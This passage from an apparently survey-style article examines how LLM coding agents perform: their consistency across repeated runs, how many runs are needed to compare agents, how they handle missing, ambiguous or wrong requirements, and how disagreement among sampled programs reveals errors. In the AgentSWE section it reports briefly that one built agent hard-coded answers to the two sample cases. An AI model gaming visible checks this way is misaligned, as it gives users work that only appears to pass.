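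Newer and stronger models have appeared since the spring, and the gap between average success and success on every attempt must shrink once the average is high enough. With five attempts per problem, a model that fails 2% of its attempts solves at least 90% of the problems all five times, even if every failure falls on a different problem. Outside code, the top five models in *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) answered 96% to 98% of simple questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

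### Repeated runs of coding agents

The table lists results from 2026 for coding agents that attempted each task several times. The benchmarks differ in difficulty, so comparing rows gives little evidence about which agent is best.

| Agent | Tasks | k | Average | At least one of k | All k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
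| GPT-5.4 in Codex | SWE Atlas | 3 | 43.5% | – | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | SWE Atlas | 3 | 41.9% | – | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in DeepSeek Harness | 45 tasks from SWE-bench | 4 | 70.6% | 88.9% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | CWE-bench | 4 | 67.1% | 79.2% | – |

The first two rows come from the 60,000 runs that Bjarnason and colleagues collected. DeepSWE-preview solved more than half of the tasks on at least one of five attempts, but it solved fewer than one in six on all five.

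The rows for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 come from *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026). In its 284 tasks, agents answer questions about a codebase, write tests for it, or restructure it without changing what it does. When all three attempts at a task must succeed, the score is about a third lower than the average. The agents' coding ability may not explain the whole drop, because a language model does part of the grading against a checklist and some requests are deliberately underspecified.

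*When Agents Fail* (2026) supplies the row for DeepSeek V4 Pro. *CWE-bench* (2026), a set of 250 defensive security tasks, supplies the row for Claude Opus 5.5, the benchmark's leader. The two figures for Opus 5.5 show that it often solved a task in some attempts and failed it in others. It succeeded in 671 of 1,000 attempts and solved 198 tasks at least once. With four attempts per task, it made 792 attempts on those 198 tasks and failed 121 of them. Each of those tasks had at most three failures, so at least 41 of the 250 tasks had both a success and a failure.

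There is less room for inconsistency between attempts when tasks are easier. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a comparison called HarnessTax, in which the strongest combination of model and agent program solved 97.8% of its attempts on a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench.

A benchmark score can stay steady from run to run while many of the individual results change. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one configuration of the model GLM-5.1 five times and got an average quality score of 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.94. Of the 32 scenarios, 15 passed every time, one failed every time, and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. In *SWE-agent* (2024), GPT-4 solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of the tasks in each of six runs, but solved 32.7% of them at least once.

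An agent's total score can stay nearly the same between runs while its results on individual tasks change, because gains on some tasks cancel losses on others. If an agent has an even chance of solving each of half the tasks in a 500-task benchmark, and a certain outcome on the rest, its score has a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points. A team that sees the same total twice may therefore wrongly conclude that the agent solved the same tasks both times.

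### Do security flaws recur?

The same caution applies to security. In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight models, at temperature 1, for three C++ programs for each of 851 competitive-programming tasks. They ran the programs with sanitizers, which detect memory errors and undefined operations such as integer overflow while a program runs.

| Model | Lowest share flagged in a generation | Highest share flagged |
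|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 8.2% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 9.5% | 10.0% |

Each model's rate varied by at most 1.8 points across the three generations. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that the rate is a stable property of these models and not an accident of one sample, which seems right. They also used a bounded model checker, which checks all inputs for violations, up to a limited number of loop repetitions. The failure rate it measured varied more, by up to 7.6 points for Qwen, but it reached a verdict on only about 40% of all programs.

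Neither result shows whether the same task produces a flaw each time. Suppose the sanitizers flag 10% of the programs in each of three generations. If the flaws always hit the same tasks, 10% of tasks are affected and asking again never helps. If they fall at random, 27% of tasks have a flaw in at least one of the three programs and only 0.1% have one in all three, so asking again would usually remove the flaw (but might introduce one where there was none). In both cases, the rate stays at 10%. Mahmud and colleagues released the results for each program, so someone could count how often the same tasks were flawed. They tested models that are small by current standards and make no claim about stronger ones.

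### How many runs are enough?

The answer depends on the comparison someone wants to make. To detect a difference d between two agents whose scores have a run-to-run standard deviation s, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use the approximation

runs per agent ≈ 16 s² / d²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with the usual 5% significance test. Bjarnason and colleagues found a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Detecting a difference of 2 points then takes 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a difference of 1 point takes 36. The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents at the command line, requires at least five trials per task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026). With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, five runs of each agent would be enough to detect a difference of about 2.7 points.

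Some published differences are far too small by this standard. In *EvoWeb* (2026), which grades agents on web applications whose requirements keep changing, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.001 apart, and each varied by about 0.025 between runs. Under the formula, telling them apart would take 10,000 runs of each. *EvoWeb* rightly treats the two as tied.

Teams that test agents on a single task of their own face more noise because they have no other tasks to average over. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on the flight-delay task. They scored each program by the probability that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The six average scores spanned 0.0095, while a typical combination's scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107 across its runs. When they compared two agents on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker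 agent came out ahead in 28% to 44% of the possible draws. Telling two agents apart on one model would have taken between 39 and 113 runs of each. But making three attempts and keeping the best program that obeyed the rules raised the median score by 0.0081, nearly as much as the spread between the six averages.

Running each task more times does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 75 of Zhou and colleagues' 100 problems on all five attempts. The Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions that they also use, gives a 95% confidence interval of 66% to 82% for the share of similar problems the model would solve that consistently. DeepSeek-R1's 74% is well inside that range. Halving the width of the interval would take about 400 problems. On *CWE-bench*, the agent that led on the public tasks was not among the leaders on the held-out ones.

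Pooling repeated runs of the same tasks can make a confidence interval too narrow. Raghavendra and colleagues give GPT-5.4's average as 43.5% plus or minus 3.3 points, a margin that treats all 852 attempts as independent. But the three attempts at each task tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, there would be only 284 independent observations and the margin would be 5.8 points. The right margin for new tasks of the same kind lies between the two.

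Five successes in five runs of a prompt are weak evidence that the model will handle it reliably. A model with a 55% chance of success on each run would succeed five times in a row about one time in twenty, so at the 95% confidence level the result only rules out chances below 55%. At the same confidence level, showing that the chance is at least 95% takes 59 successes in a row, and showing that it is at least 99% takes 299.

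## What models do with missing or conflicting requirements

Solving many benchmark problems shows only that a model can handle descriptions that agree with the tests. Ordinary requests leave things out, use ambiguous words, contradict themselves or contain mistakes. Most studies of these defects introduce them into the descriptions of benchmark problems and keep the original tests.

### Omission, ambiguity, contradiction and error

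In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) made an incomplete, an ambiguous and a contradictory version of each problem in HumanEval and MBPP. The table shows their versions of one MBPP problem, with programs a model might write for each. The last row is an invented example in which someone asks for a repair but misdiagnoses the bug.

| Defect | What the model receives | Programs it might write |
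|---|---|---|
| None | "get the n smallest items from a dataset" | `sorted(data)[:n]` |
| Omission | "get items from a dataset" | `data[:n]` or `list(data)` |
| Ambiguity | "select the smallest of a data group" | `min(data)` or `sorted(data)[:n]` |
| Contradiction | "get the n smallest items from a dataset, but return one item only" | `sorted(data)[:n]` or `min(data)` |
| Wrong instruction | `sorted(data)[:n-1]`, with the advice to reverse the sort order | `sorted(data, reverse=True)[:n-1]` |

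The omission leaves open which items to return and how many. In the ambiguous version, "the smallest" could mean one item or a group, and a reader may notice only one meaning. In the contradictory version, no program can satisfy all the requirements, at least when n is greater than 1.

A wrong instruction is clear and possible to follow, but following it does not produce what the person wants. In the last row, reversing the sort order does not fix the bug, which is that `n-1` returns one item too few. The bill-splitting pseudocode was wrong in the same way, since every faithful translation left the restaurant a cent short. An omission enlarges the set of programs that conform to the instructions, a contradiction empties it, and a wrong instruction can exclude every program the person would accept.

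### How a model fills an omission

A model given an incomplete description normally writes a complete program anyway. It fills the gaps with whatever its training made probable, which is usually right if the person wants what most people want.

One MBPP problem asks for the volume of a triangular prism. When Larbi and colleagues removed the word "triangular", the model wrote a function that expects the area of the base as an input. In outline, the two programs are:

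```
def volume(base, height, length):      # "triangular prism"
    return base * height / 2 * length

def volume(base_area, height):         # "prism"
    return base_area * height
```

The second is the general formula for a prism, which is a sensible answer to the shorter request. It fails because the tests supply the measurements of a triangle.

A model can sometimes write a correct program from very little description. Zi, Menon and Guha (2025), in *More Than a Score*, gave Qwen2.5-Coder-14B only the function's name and arguments for each HumanEval problem, and it still solved 28% of them. A name such as `greatest_common_divisor` determines most of the program. Some of that success may come from memorization, since HumanEval solutions have circulated online for years.

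How often a model guesses a missing requirement correctly depends on how common the requirement is. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, GPT-4o and o3-mini on explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. It collected 20 plausible requirements for each task, stated 10 of them in each prompt, and measured how often the output satisfied the stated and the unstated ones. None of the tasks involves writing a program, so the rates may differ for code.

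In 41.1% of cases, a given model and prompt met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for format requirements, such as putting a summary at the beginning, but only 22.9% for requirements that apply under certain conditions, such as warning travellers about the weather. This difference is consistent with models falling back on common practice, since a summary suits almost any explanation but a weather warning suits only some trips. Similarly, a model writing a bill-splitting program will probably make it show two decimal places without being asked, which is right for dollars but wrong for yen.

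These defaults are also less stable than stated requirements. Across updates within the GPT-4o and Llama 3 families, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20% in accuracy, nearly twice the share for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that readers could skim. Accuracy also varied between rewrites of a prompt, more than twice as much for unstated requirements as for stated ones. Most updates changed little or brought improvements, so a team could rely on a default for months before losing it. A test for the default would catch the loss even if the prompt never mentions the requirement.

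### Damaged descriptions with unchanged tests

The table shows the pass rates that Larbi and colleagues measured for two of their seven models, with one attempt per problem.

| Description | Qwen2.5-32B, HumanEval | GPT-4, HumanEval | Qwen2.5-32B, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0% | 73.8% | 50.3% |
| Incomplete | 61.1% | 45.1% | 31.2% |
| Ambiguous | 56.1% | 34.8% | 32.8% |
| Contradictory | 8.5% | 6.7% | 14.7% |

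Both models are now old, but their failures are still instructive. GPT-4's programs ran without an error on 98% of the incomplete HumanEval descriptions, and more than half of all its answers ran but gave wrong results, with no error to warn the user. The models were also poor at recognising damaged descriptions when asked to. The best score for telling clear descriptions from unclear ones was 0.47, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

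The drop for contradictory descriptions looks worse than it is because several of them change what the function should return. One HumanEval problem asks for a list of strings joined into a single string, and its contradictory version asks for an integer. The tests still expect a string, so a model that follows the new request fails. The low rates therefore show that models did not restore the original requirement, which they could not be expected to know. For the prism, the contradictory version mixed a request for code with one for a written formula, and the model returned both. Some of the ambiguous versions are closer to riddles than to ordinary loose wording. A request to swap upper and lower case became one in which letters "that normally stand tall now crouch".

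*When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* uses smaller edits and a second benchmark with longer descriptions. The study tested ten models, the newest being GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, on 164 problems from HumanEval and 1,055 from LiveCodeBench. One edit deleted a single requirement, another replaced precise words and names with vaguer ones, and a third added typos and broken formatting. Each model gave one answer per description at temperature 0.

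| Edit | HumanEval, change in pass rate | LiveCodeBench, change in pass rate | HumanEval, repairs per breakage | LiveCodeBench, repairs per breakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One requirement deleted | −11.8 points | −0.9 points | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| Vaguer wording | −7.1 points | −0.2 points | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Typing errors and formatting | −1.5 points | −0.4 points | – | – |

A repair is a problem that the model failed with the original description but solved with the edited one, and a breakage is the reverse. When LiveCodeBench descriptions were made vaguer, repairs and breakages were almost equally common.

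The study attributes the difference between the benchmarks to redundancy. A LiveCodeBench description has sample inputs and outputs, a list of limits and a specification of the input format, and these often repeat the same information. One problem asks for the smallest possible sum of n distinct positive integers, no two of which add up to k. Deleting "distinct positive" allows negative numbers, so there is no smallest sum. But the description still includes a sample in which n is 5, k is 4 and the answer is 18. A careful reader can recover the missing words from this sample, because it rules out both negative numbers and five 1s, which would add up to 5.

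Redundancy probably helps, but less than the averages suggest. The ten models together solved about 1,200 of their 1,640 HumanEval attempts with the original descriptions, and deleting a requirement broke 240 of those, or 20%. On LiveCodeBench they solved about 2,580 of 10,550, and the deletion broke 387, or 15%, which is fairly close to the HumanEval rate. The net effect on LiveCodeBench is small mainly because the models had failed nearly 8,000 attempts there, so even a low rate of repair produced 294 new successes. HumanEval had only about 440 failures to repair. For someone who already has a good prompt, the relevant figure is the rate of breakage, which is substantial on both benchmarks.

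Many of the changes may also have little to do with the missing requirement. If the study's overall totals for LiveCodeBench cover all three edits, typing errors and bad formatting, which remove no information, caused about 296 repairs and 338 breakages, nearly as many as deletion did. Their effects reflect the same sensitivity to wording that makes a deterministic model change its program when one word of the prompt changes.

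### The road network

One LiveCodeBench problem gives a set of cities and roads, with a single route between any two cities, and asks for the shortest trip that visits them all. A traveller who has to return to the start must use every road twice. Someone who can stop anywhere saves the way back, and the most they can save is the length of the longest route between two cities. The answer is therefore

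2 × (total length of all roads) − (length of the longest route)

Suppose three roads of length 2, 3 and 4 lead out from a central city. The longest route is 3 + 4 = 7, and the shortest trip is twice the total road length minus that route, or 18 − 7 = 11. Claude Sonnet 4's first program subtracted the longest single road instead, which gives 18 − 4 = 14. The original description stated that no road is longer than 10⁹, and a note beside a sample warned of overflow, where a number is too large for its storage. After the upper limit was deleted, the model wrote a program that searched for the longest route and passed.

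According to the study, the limit and the warning steered the model toward a memorised shortcut. Of Claude Sonnet 4's 54 repairs after a deletion, the study attributes 19 to removing limits that suggested the wrong algorithm and 21 to removing limits that led the model to read the input in the wrong format. These explanations are plausible, but they rest on one answer before the edit and one after. Deleting an unrelated sentence might have had the same effect. The study describes its results as hypotheses for later experiments.

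The paper reports 27 problems on which deletion led to repairs in at least two models, and takes this as a sign that something in those descriptions was misleading. But if each model's repairs had been spread across the problems at random, about 31 problems would have been repaired in at least two models. The evidence is somewhat better for vaguer wording, which led to repairs in at least two models on 69 problems, compared with about 58 expected by chance.

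The road-network example also does not show that leaving out a requirement can help. The deleted line stated a limit on the input, but Python's integers do not overflow, so a correct Python program is the same with or without that limit. In 20 of the 27 problems, the deletion removed only a limit on the values or size of the input. On HumanEval, by contrast, a deletion could remove the task's central requirement. In one problem, the original task is to insert a number between every two neighbouring elements of a list, but the edited task is only to insert the number into the list.

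### Requirements that a repository implies

A request to change existing software leaves far more unstated than a contest problem does, because most of the surrounding code has to keep working as before. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) measures how coding agents handle these unstated requirements on 163 tasks from 31 Python and Java projects. Each task pairs a real request with the code as it was at the time, and the tests come from the change that the project's developers eventually accepted.

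In a task from the data-cleaning program OpenRefine, a user complains that importing a tab-separated file strips spaces from the ends of cells even when the option to strip them is off. The fix takes two lines. The same code also imports comma-separated files, which the user doesn't mention but which must behave as before. A developer who knows the project would probably leave those imports alone, but an agent might change the setting for both formats and still do everything the user asked.

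For each task, GPT-5.4 listed such implied requirements using the request, the code, the developers' discussion and the accepted change. Two of the researchers then reviewed every item. The lists averaged 4.5 requirements per task, even though the requests were about 300 words long.

Three agent programs (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode) each ran with six models: Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2, GPT-5.6 Terra, MiniMax-M3 and Kimi K3. Each of the 18 combinations attempted every task twice, with nobody to ask. They solved 31.5% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.6 Sol then compared each failed run with the list and with a reference plan, and assigned the failure to one stage of the work.

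| Result of a run | Lowest and highest share among the 18 combinations |
|---|---|
| Solved | 17.8% to 49.7% |
| Failed on requirements | 24.5% to 46.0% |
| Failed on planning | 5.5% to 17.8% |
| Failed on writing the code | 7.4% to 37.4% |

Missed requirements were the largest cause of failure for most combinations of agent program and model. The method makes this result more likely, because it assigns each failure to the earliest stage at which something went wrong. If an agent overlooks an implied requirement and also writes faulty code, the failure counts only under requirements. The share of runs that fail this way depends on the agent program as well as the model. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Codex solved 40.5% of the tasks and Claude Code 39.3%, but missed requirements accounted for 26.4% of Codex's runs and 40.5% of Claude Code's.

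Because the list draws on the accepted change, it may also include choices that other competent developers would have made differently. A direct test would give the agents the missing items and count how many more tasks they solve. Until then, the shares are best read as a rough upper estimate of how many more tasks agents could solve by recovering requirements better. Even so, agents that can search an entire codebase miss much of what it implies. Codex's runs covered only about 42% of the listed items on code structure and about the same share of those on the meaning of data.

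### Obedience to wrong instructions

People who report a bug often add a theory about its cause, which may be wrong. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026) gave five models 538 faulty Python programs to repair, each with its problem description. In one condition the models also received a correct diagnosis, and in another they received a confident diagnosis that blamed code unrelated to the bug.

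One of the programs calls `to_back`, but the method is actually named `to_backt`, so the program crashes whenever it makes that call. The wrong diagnosis placed the bug in a different method, `to_right`, and included instructions for rewriting one of its branches. Qwen3-Coder made that incorrect change, and the program passed only 5 of its 99 tests.

The table gives the share of programs that passed every test after the repair.

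| Model | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 96% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90% | 66% |
| GLM-5 | 87% | 56% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 74% | 58% |

All five models did worse with the wrong diagnosis, but each still repaired more than half of the programs. The difference between the columns combines two effects, because the models in the second column received bad advice and also lacked useful advice. Comparing the wrong diagnosis with a third condition, in which the models received no diagnosis, is fairer. In that comparison, the wrong diagnosis lowered the pass rate for the three open-weight models but not for GPT-5.3 Codex or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

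When the researchers asked the same models separately whether the diagnosis identified the real cause, they mostly answered correctly that it did not. Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that models recognise a wrong instruction and follow it anyway. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the models may never have judged the diagnosis while repairing the code. The separate question prompted them to check the diagnosis, while the repair request prompted them to act on it, and most of them wrote their repairs with reasoning switched off. This suggests that having the model assess a diagnosis before it edits anything would be a simple precaution.

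The study also reports that more reasoning did not help, but each answer had a limit of 5,000 tokens, and several models reached it before they wrote any code. The experiment therefore cannot show what they would have done with a higher limit.

Repeated bad advice did lasting damage. When a wrong diagnosis had made a program worse, the model repairing it received a failing test and a new wrong diagnosis from another model in each of up to five further rounds. Most of these programs never recovered, and most still failed after up to five more rounds without advice. These were the programs each model had already handled worst, so a typical bug would be fixed more often. Still, someone whose suggestions keep failing would probably do better to return to the original code than to continue from the latest version.

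### When more detail helps

Added detail improves a program when it rules out something the model would otherwise do. Zi and colleagues tested this by varying the length of the description. GPT-4.1 first wrote a step-by-step account of how to solve each problem, and a smaller model condensed it to fixed lengths. The problems came from HumanEval and from ParEval, a scientific computing benchmark. Some of the ParEval problems required OpenMP, a system for dividing work among processor cores. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B.

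| Description | HumanEval | ParEval with OpenMP |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the function's name and arguments | 28.0% | 48.3% |
| The benchmark's original | 86.6% | 66.7% |
| Summary of up to 200 words | 92.1% | 80.0% |
| Full step-by-step account | 86.0% | 96.7% |

On HumanEval, most of the benefit of a longer description came from the first 50 to 100 words. Results on the parallel programming problems kept improving up to the full description, presumably because fewer of their details are common enough for a model to guess. Longer descriptions more often specified inputs, outputs, edge cases and individual steps. Zi and colleagues suggest these are the details worth adding, although they did not test each kind separately.

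The 96.7% needs a caveat because GPT-4.1 wrote the full accounts from working solutions, and the researchers revised or regenerated 19 of the 60 for OpenMP until Qwen2.5-Coder-14B itself reached a pass rate of at least 80%. The result shows that the model can carry out a correct method when given one, but a person who has not solved the problem could not write such an account. Beginners struggle to write even much less detailed descriptions. Zi and colleagues cite an analysis of new programmers' prompts that found vital details were often missing.

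Adding detail to a prompt has no effect when the model would have behaved that way anyway or when another part of the prompt already conveys it. Yang and colleagues found that models satisfied 65.2% of the requirements taken from developers' existing prompts even when the prompt left them out. Removing those requirements would make a prompt shorter, but the next model update could then change the behaviour. Keeping them all makes the list longer, and models follow each requirement less reliably as the list grows.

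Examples are a particularly effective kind of detail, but a model may treat them as the whole task. In *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent must build another agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs, from a written requirement and two sample cases. Six hidden cases then test parts of the requirement that the samples do not illustrate. The text covers everything these cases test, so the coding agent does not need to guess what is required.

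The main comparison ran GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, two DeepSeek-V4 models and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in Codex. In eleven runs, the new agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the sample cases, but these agents averaged only 9.9 on the hidden cases. One had hard-coded answers to the two samples. Overlooked requirements do not explain all of the difference, because 58% of the hidden runs the researchers traced failed basic checks, mostly by crashing or running out of time.

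Wang and colleagues also varied the number of sample cases on two tasks, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the builder and three builds per condition.

| Sample cases | PDF translation, hidden score | Editable slides from a document, hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 34.3 | 33.5 |
| 4 | 33.2 | 15.2 |

Two samples made a large difference on both tasks, and adding two more did not help further. The lower score for slides with four samples could be chance, since there were so few builds.

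Detail misleads when it is wrong, and can also mislead when it prescribes an unsuitable method. In another experiment on the same two tasks, Wang and colleagues told the builder which components to use and how to connect them. The score for PDF translation barely changed, from 39.2 to 40.4, but the score for slides fell from 29.6 to 7.4. Zi and colleagues' step-by-step accounts also prescribed a method and raised the pass rate, but those methods came from solutions already known to work. Someone without a working solution is usually safer describing the result they want, including the unusual cases, than dictating how to produce it.

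## When repeated samples agree on the wrong program

People often do not notice when they leave something out of a description. An easy way to check for omissions is to ask the model for the same program several times, run all the versions on the same inputs and group those that behave alike. This requires no test oracle, because it compares the programs only with one another.

Suppose someone samples ten programs for Lahiri's request to remove duplicates from a list. On the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, some may return 1, 2, 3, 4 and others 1, 3, 4. Grouping the programs by output then gives two clusters, however much the code within each varies. On the list 1, 2, 3, all ten would return 1, 2, 3 and form a single cluster, so the check works only with inputs on which the programs' outputs differ.

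Disagreement between the programs usually means that something is wrong or undecided, but agreement is much weaker evidence that they do what was asked, because a model can misread a description the same way every time.

### Incoherence and its bound

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turned the comparison into a measure. Let Π, Π₁ and Π₂ be programs drawn independently from a model for the description d, let X be a random input, and let f* be the correct function. Then

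pointwise error = Pr[Π(X) ≠ f*(X)]

incoherence = Pr[Π₁(X) ≠ Π₂(X)]

The error is called "pointwise" because it is the chance of a wrong output on one typical input, whereas a benchmark usually rejects a whole program for a single wrong output. Estimating this error requires a reference program, while incoherence can be estimated from only samples from the model and some inputs.

Incoherence is at most twice the error. If Π₁(X) and Π₂(X) differ, at least one of them does not equal f*(X) and is therefore wrong. So the probability that they differ is at most the sum of the probabilities that each is wrong. Both programs come from the same distribution, so each of those probabilities equals the error.

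Suppose that on one input seven of ten programs return 12 and three return 13. Two programs picked at random with replacement disagree with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, so the error on that input is at least half that, 0.21. The true error is 0.3 if the seven are right, 0.7 if the three are right and 1 if 12 and 13 are both wrong, but incoherence is 0.42 in all three cases. The bound is much closer when mistakes are rare. If one program in a hundred gives a wrong output, incoherence is 0.0198 and the bound is 0.0099, just under the true error of 0.01.

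### How many errors disagreement reveals

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 4 Opus, on HumanEval and the hand-checked edition of MBPP. They had each model write ten programs per task and ran them on 1,000 inputs made by slightly changing the benchmark's own inputs. A task counted as faulty if any sampled output was wrong, and incoherence detected the fault if any of the compared outputs differed. On average, incoherence detected 69% of faulty tasks on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval.

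The researchers also ranked the models both by the share of tasks without errors and by the share without disagreement. The rank correlation was 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval, where 1 would mean the same order. Someone could therefore use disagreement to compare models on tasks that have no reference solution. Agreement is less reliable for judging a single task. When the programs agreed on everything, the average error was still 19% on MBPP, compared with 30% over all tasks, and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 11%.

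Detection also varies a great deal between models, as the paper's extended version (2025) shows.

| Model | HumanEval error | HumanEval faults detected | MBPP error | MBPP faults detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 21.4% | 92% | 40.2% | 94% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.4% | 85% | 30.4% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 70% | 27.7% | 72% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 6.3% | 30% | 27.2% | 48% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.1% | 28% | 26.9% | 40% |

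The two Claude models made the fewest errors on HumanEval, and their errors were the hardest to detect. An accurate model's errors are not always hard to detect, since a DeepSeek R1 model had a HumanEval error of 7.2% and disagreement among its samples revealed 75% of its faulty tasks. But disagreement reveals few errors when a model rarely varies its answer.

Sampling more programs improves detection but costs more. With GPT-4o, two programs per task detected 40% of the faulty MBPP tasks, ten detected 72% and fifty detected 81%, while the cost rose from under $2 to $44. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 increased detection from 54% to 81% at almost no extra cost. Deterministic decoding would detect no faults, because incoherence would be zero on every task whether the programs were right or wrong.

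### When more than one behaviour is acceptable

Valentin and colleagues write that their method "never produces false positives". This follows from their assumption that every task has exactly one correct, deterministic function. That assumption is reasonable for benchmarks, such as LiveCodeBench, that exclude problems with several correct answers, but many ordinary requests have more than one.

Suppose the diners ask for shares that add up to the bill and differ by at most a cent. Half of the sampled programs give the leftover cent to the first diner, and half give it to the last. For a bill of 100.00 split among three, two random programs disagree with probability 0.5, so the bound implies an error of at least 0.25. The true error is zero, because the diners would accept either result. The proof fails here because its first step assumes that two different outputs cannot both be right. The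 bound is guaranteed only for inputs with exactly one acceptable output.

Someone could avoid the false alarm by comparing the property that matters, such as whether the shares add up, instead of the raw outputs. But that check is itself a test oracle, and a person who could write it would have little need to count disagreements. The alarm still has some use because it reveals a choice that the description left open.

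### Turning disagreement into questions

*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses disagreement in this way to decide when a model should ask the user a question. The model first writes a few test inputs, and the software makes many more by changing them slightly, such as by adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. The model then writes several programs, which run on all the inputs. If every output matches, ClarifyGPT treats the description as clear and returns one of the programs. Otherwise it clusters the programs, takes one from each cluster and has the model use their differences to work out what is unclear in the description. For the duplicates request, it might ask whether a repeated number should appear once or not at all. ClarifyGPT adds the user's answers to the end of the description, and the model writes the final program from that.

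In the original test, which used GPT-4, the method flagged 140 of 427 MBPP problems as ambiguous and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten people answered the questions, and the pass rate rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. The participants could see the benchmark's tests while answering, so they knew the intended behaviour more precisely than many real users would.

ClarifyGPT treats disagreement among sampled programs as a sign that the description is ambiguous, and agreement as a sign that it is clear. But programs can also disagree because one of them has an ordinary bug, and then the user has to answer an unnecessary question. Wrongly treating a description as clear is worse, because the user receives a wrong program and no question.

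### Semantic collapse

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, measured how often agreement between samples is misleading. They call it semantic collapse when all the programs a model produces for a description behave alike even though the description allows several behaviours. Collapse is benign if the shared behaviour is the intended one and detrimental if it is not, but nobody can tell which from the samples alone.

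Their leading example is MBPP/294, a task that asks for the maximum value in a heterogeneous list, one that mixes types such as numbers and strings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that return the largest number of any kind, but the benchmark's tests expect the largest integer. For a list containing "a", 3, 7.5 and 5, the programs would return 7.5, but the tests would require 5. Because the programs agree with each other, ClarifyGPT would group them into one cluster and ask no clarifying question.

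To detect collapse, Richter and Papadakis sample one program at a time, run it on a fixed set of inputs, and compare its outputs with those of the first program. If any output differs, the search ends, because the model has produced a second behaviour. If k programs in a row match, the algorithm reports a collapse. Descriptions that produce varied programs therefore need few samples, while each collapsed one needs all k.

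They sampled ten programs per task from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B at a temperature of 0.8. The tasks came from versions of MBPP and HumanEval with extra tests, and from 182 LiveCodeBench problems from 2025. With the original descriptions, all ten programs agreed and were wrong on about 3% or more of the HumanEval tasks, 10% to 16% of the MBPP tasks and 18% to 32% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. They then repeated the test with altered descriptions, including the ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory MBPP versions by Larbi and colleagues. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1-mini.

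| Altered benchmark | Agree and wrong, original description | Agree and wrong, altered description | Agree, right or wrong, altered description |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 11.1% | 23.0% | 50.3% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 11.1% | 32.3% | 56.1% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 11.1% | 49.7% | 57.1% |
| HumanEval, underspecified | 3.0% | 11.0% | 76.2% |
| LiveCodeBench, underspecified | 32.4% | 31.9% | 53.3% |

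Dividing the third column by the fourth gives the chance that ten matching programs are all wrong. It is 14% on the altered HumanEval, 46% on the ambiguous MBPP and 87% on the contradictory MBPP. The HumanEval descriptions still contain sample inputs and outputs, which probably explains much of the difference.

Damaging a description makes programs disagree more often on average. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, incoherence rose to 2.79 times its original level. ClarifyGPT's premise therefore holds on average, but the method has to classify descriptions one at a time, and many damaged descriptions produced no disagreement.

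In practice, nobody would have the benchmark's test inputs. When Richter and Papadakis replaced them with 1,000 generated inputs per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of wrong agreement rose by a relative 3% to 14% on most of the altered benchmarks, because the generated inputs missed some differences between the programs. On LiveCodeBench, the rate fell by about half.

#### What ten matching programs rule out

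Agreement among ten samples might be luck. If the model produces some other behaviour with probability ε, the chance that k samples all miss it is (1 − ε)ᵏ. To keep that chance below δ, the number of samples has to be at least

k = log(δ) / log(1 − ε)

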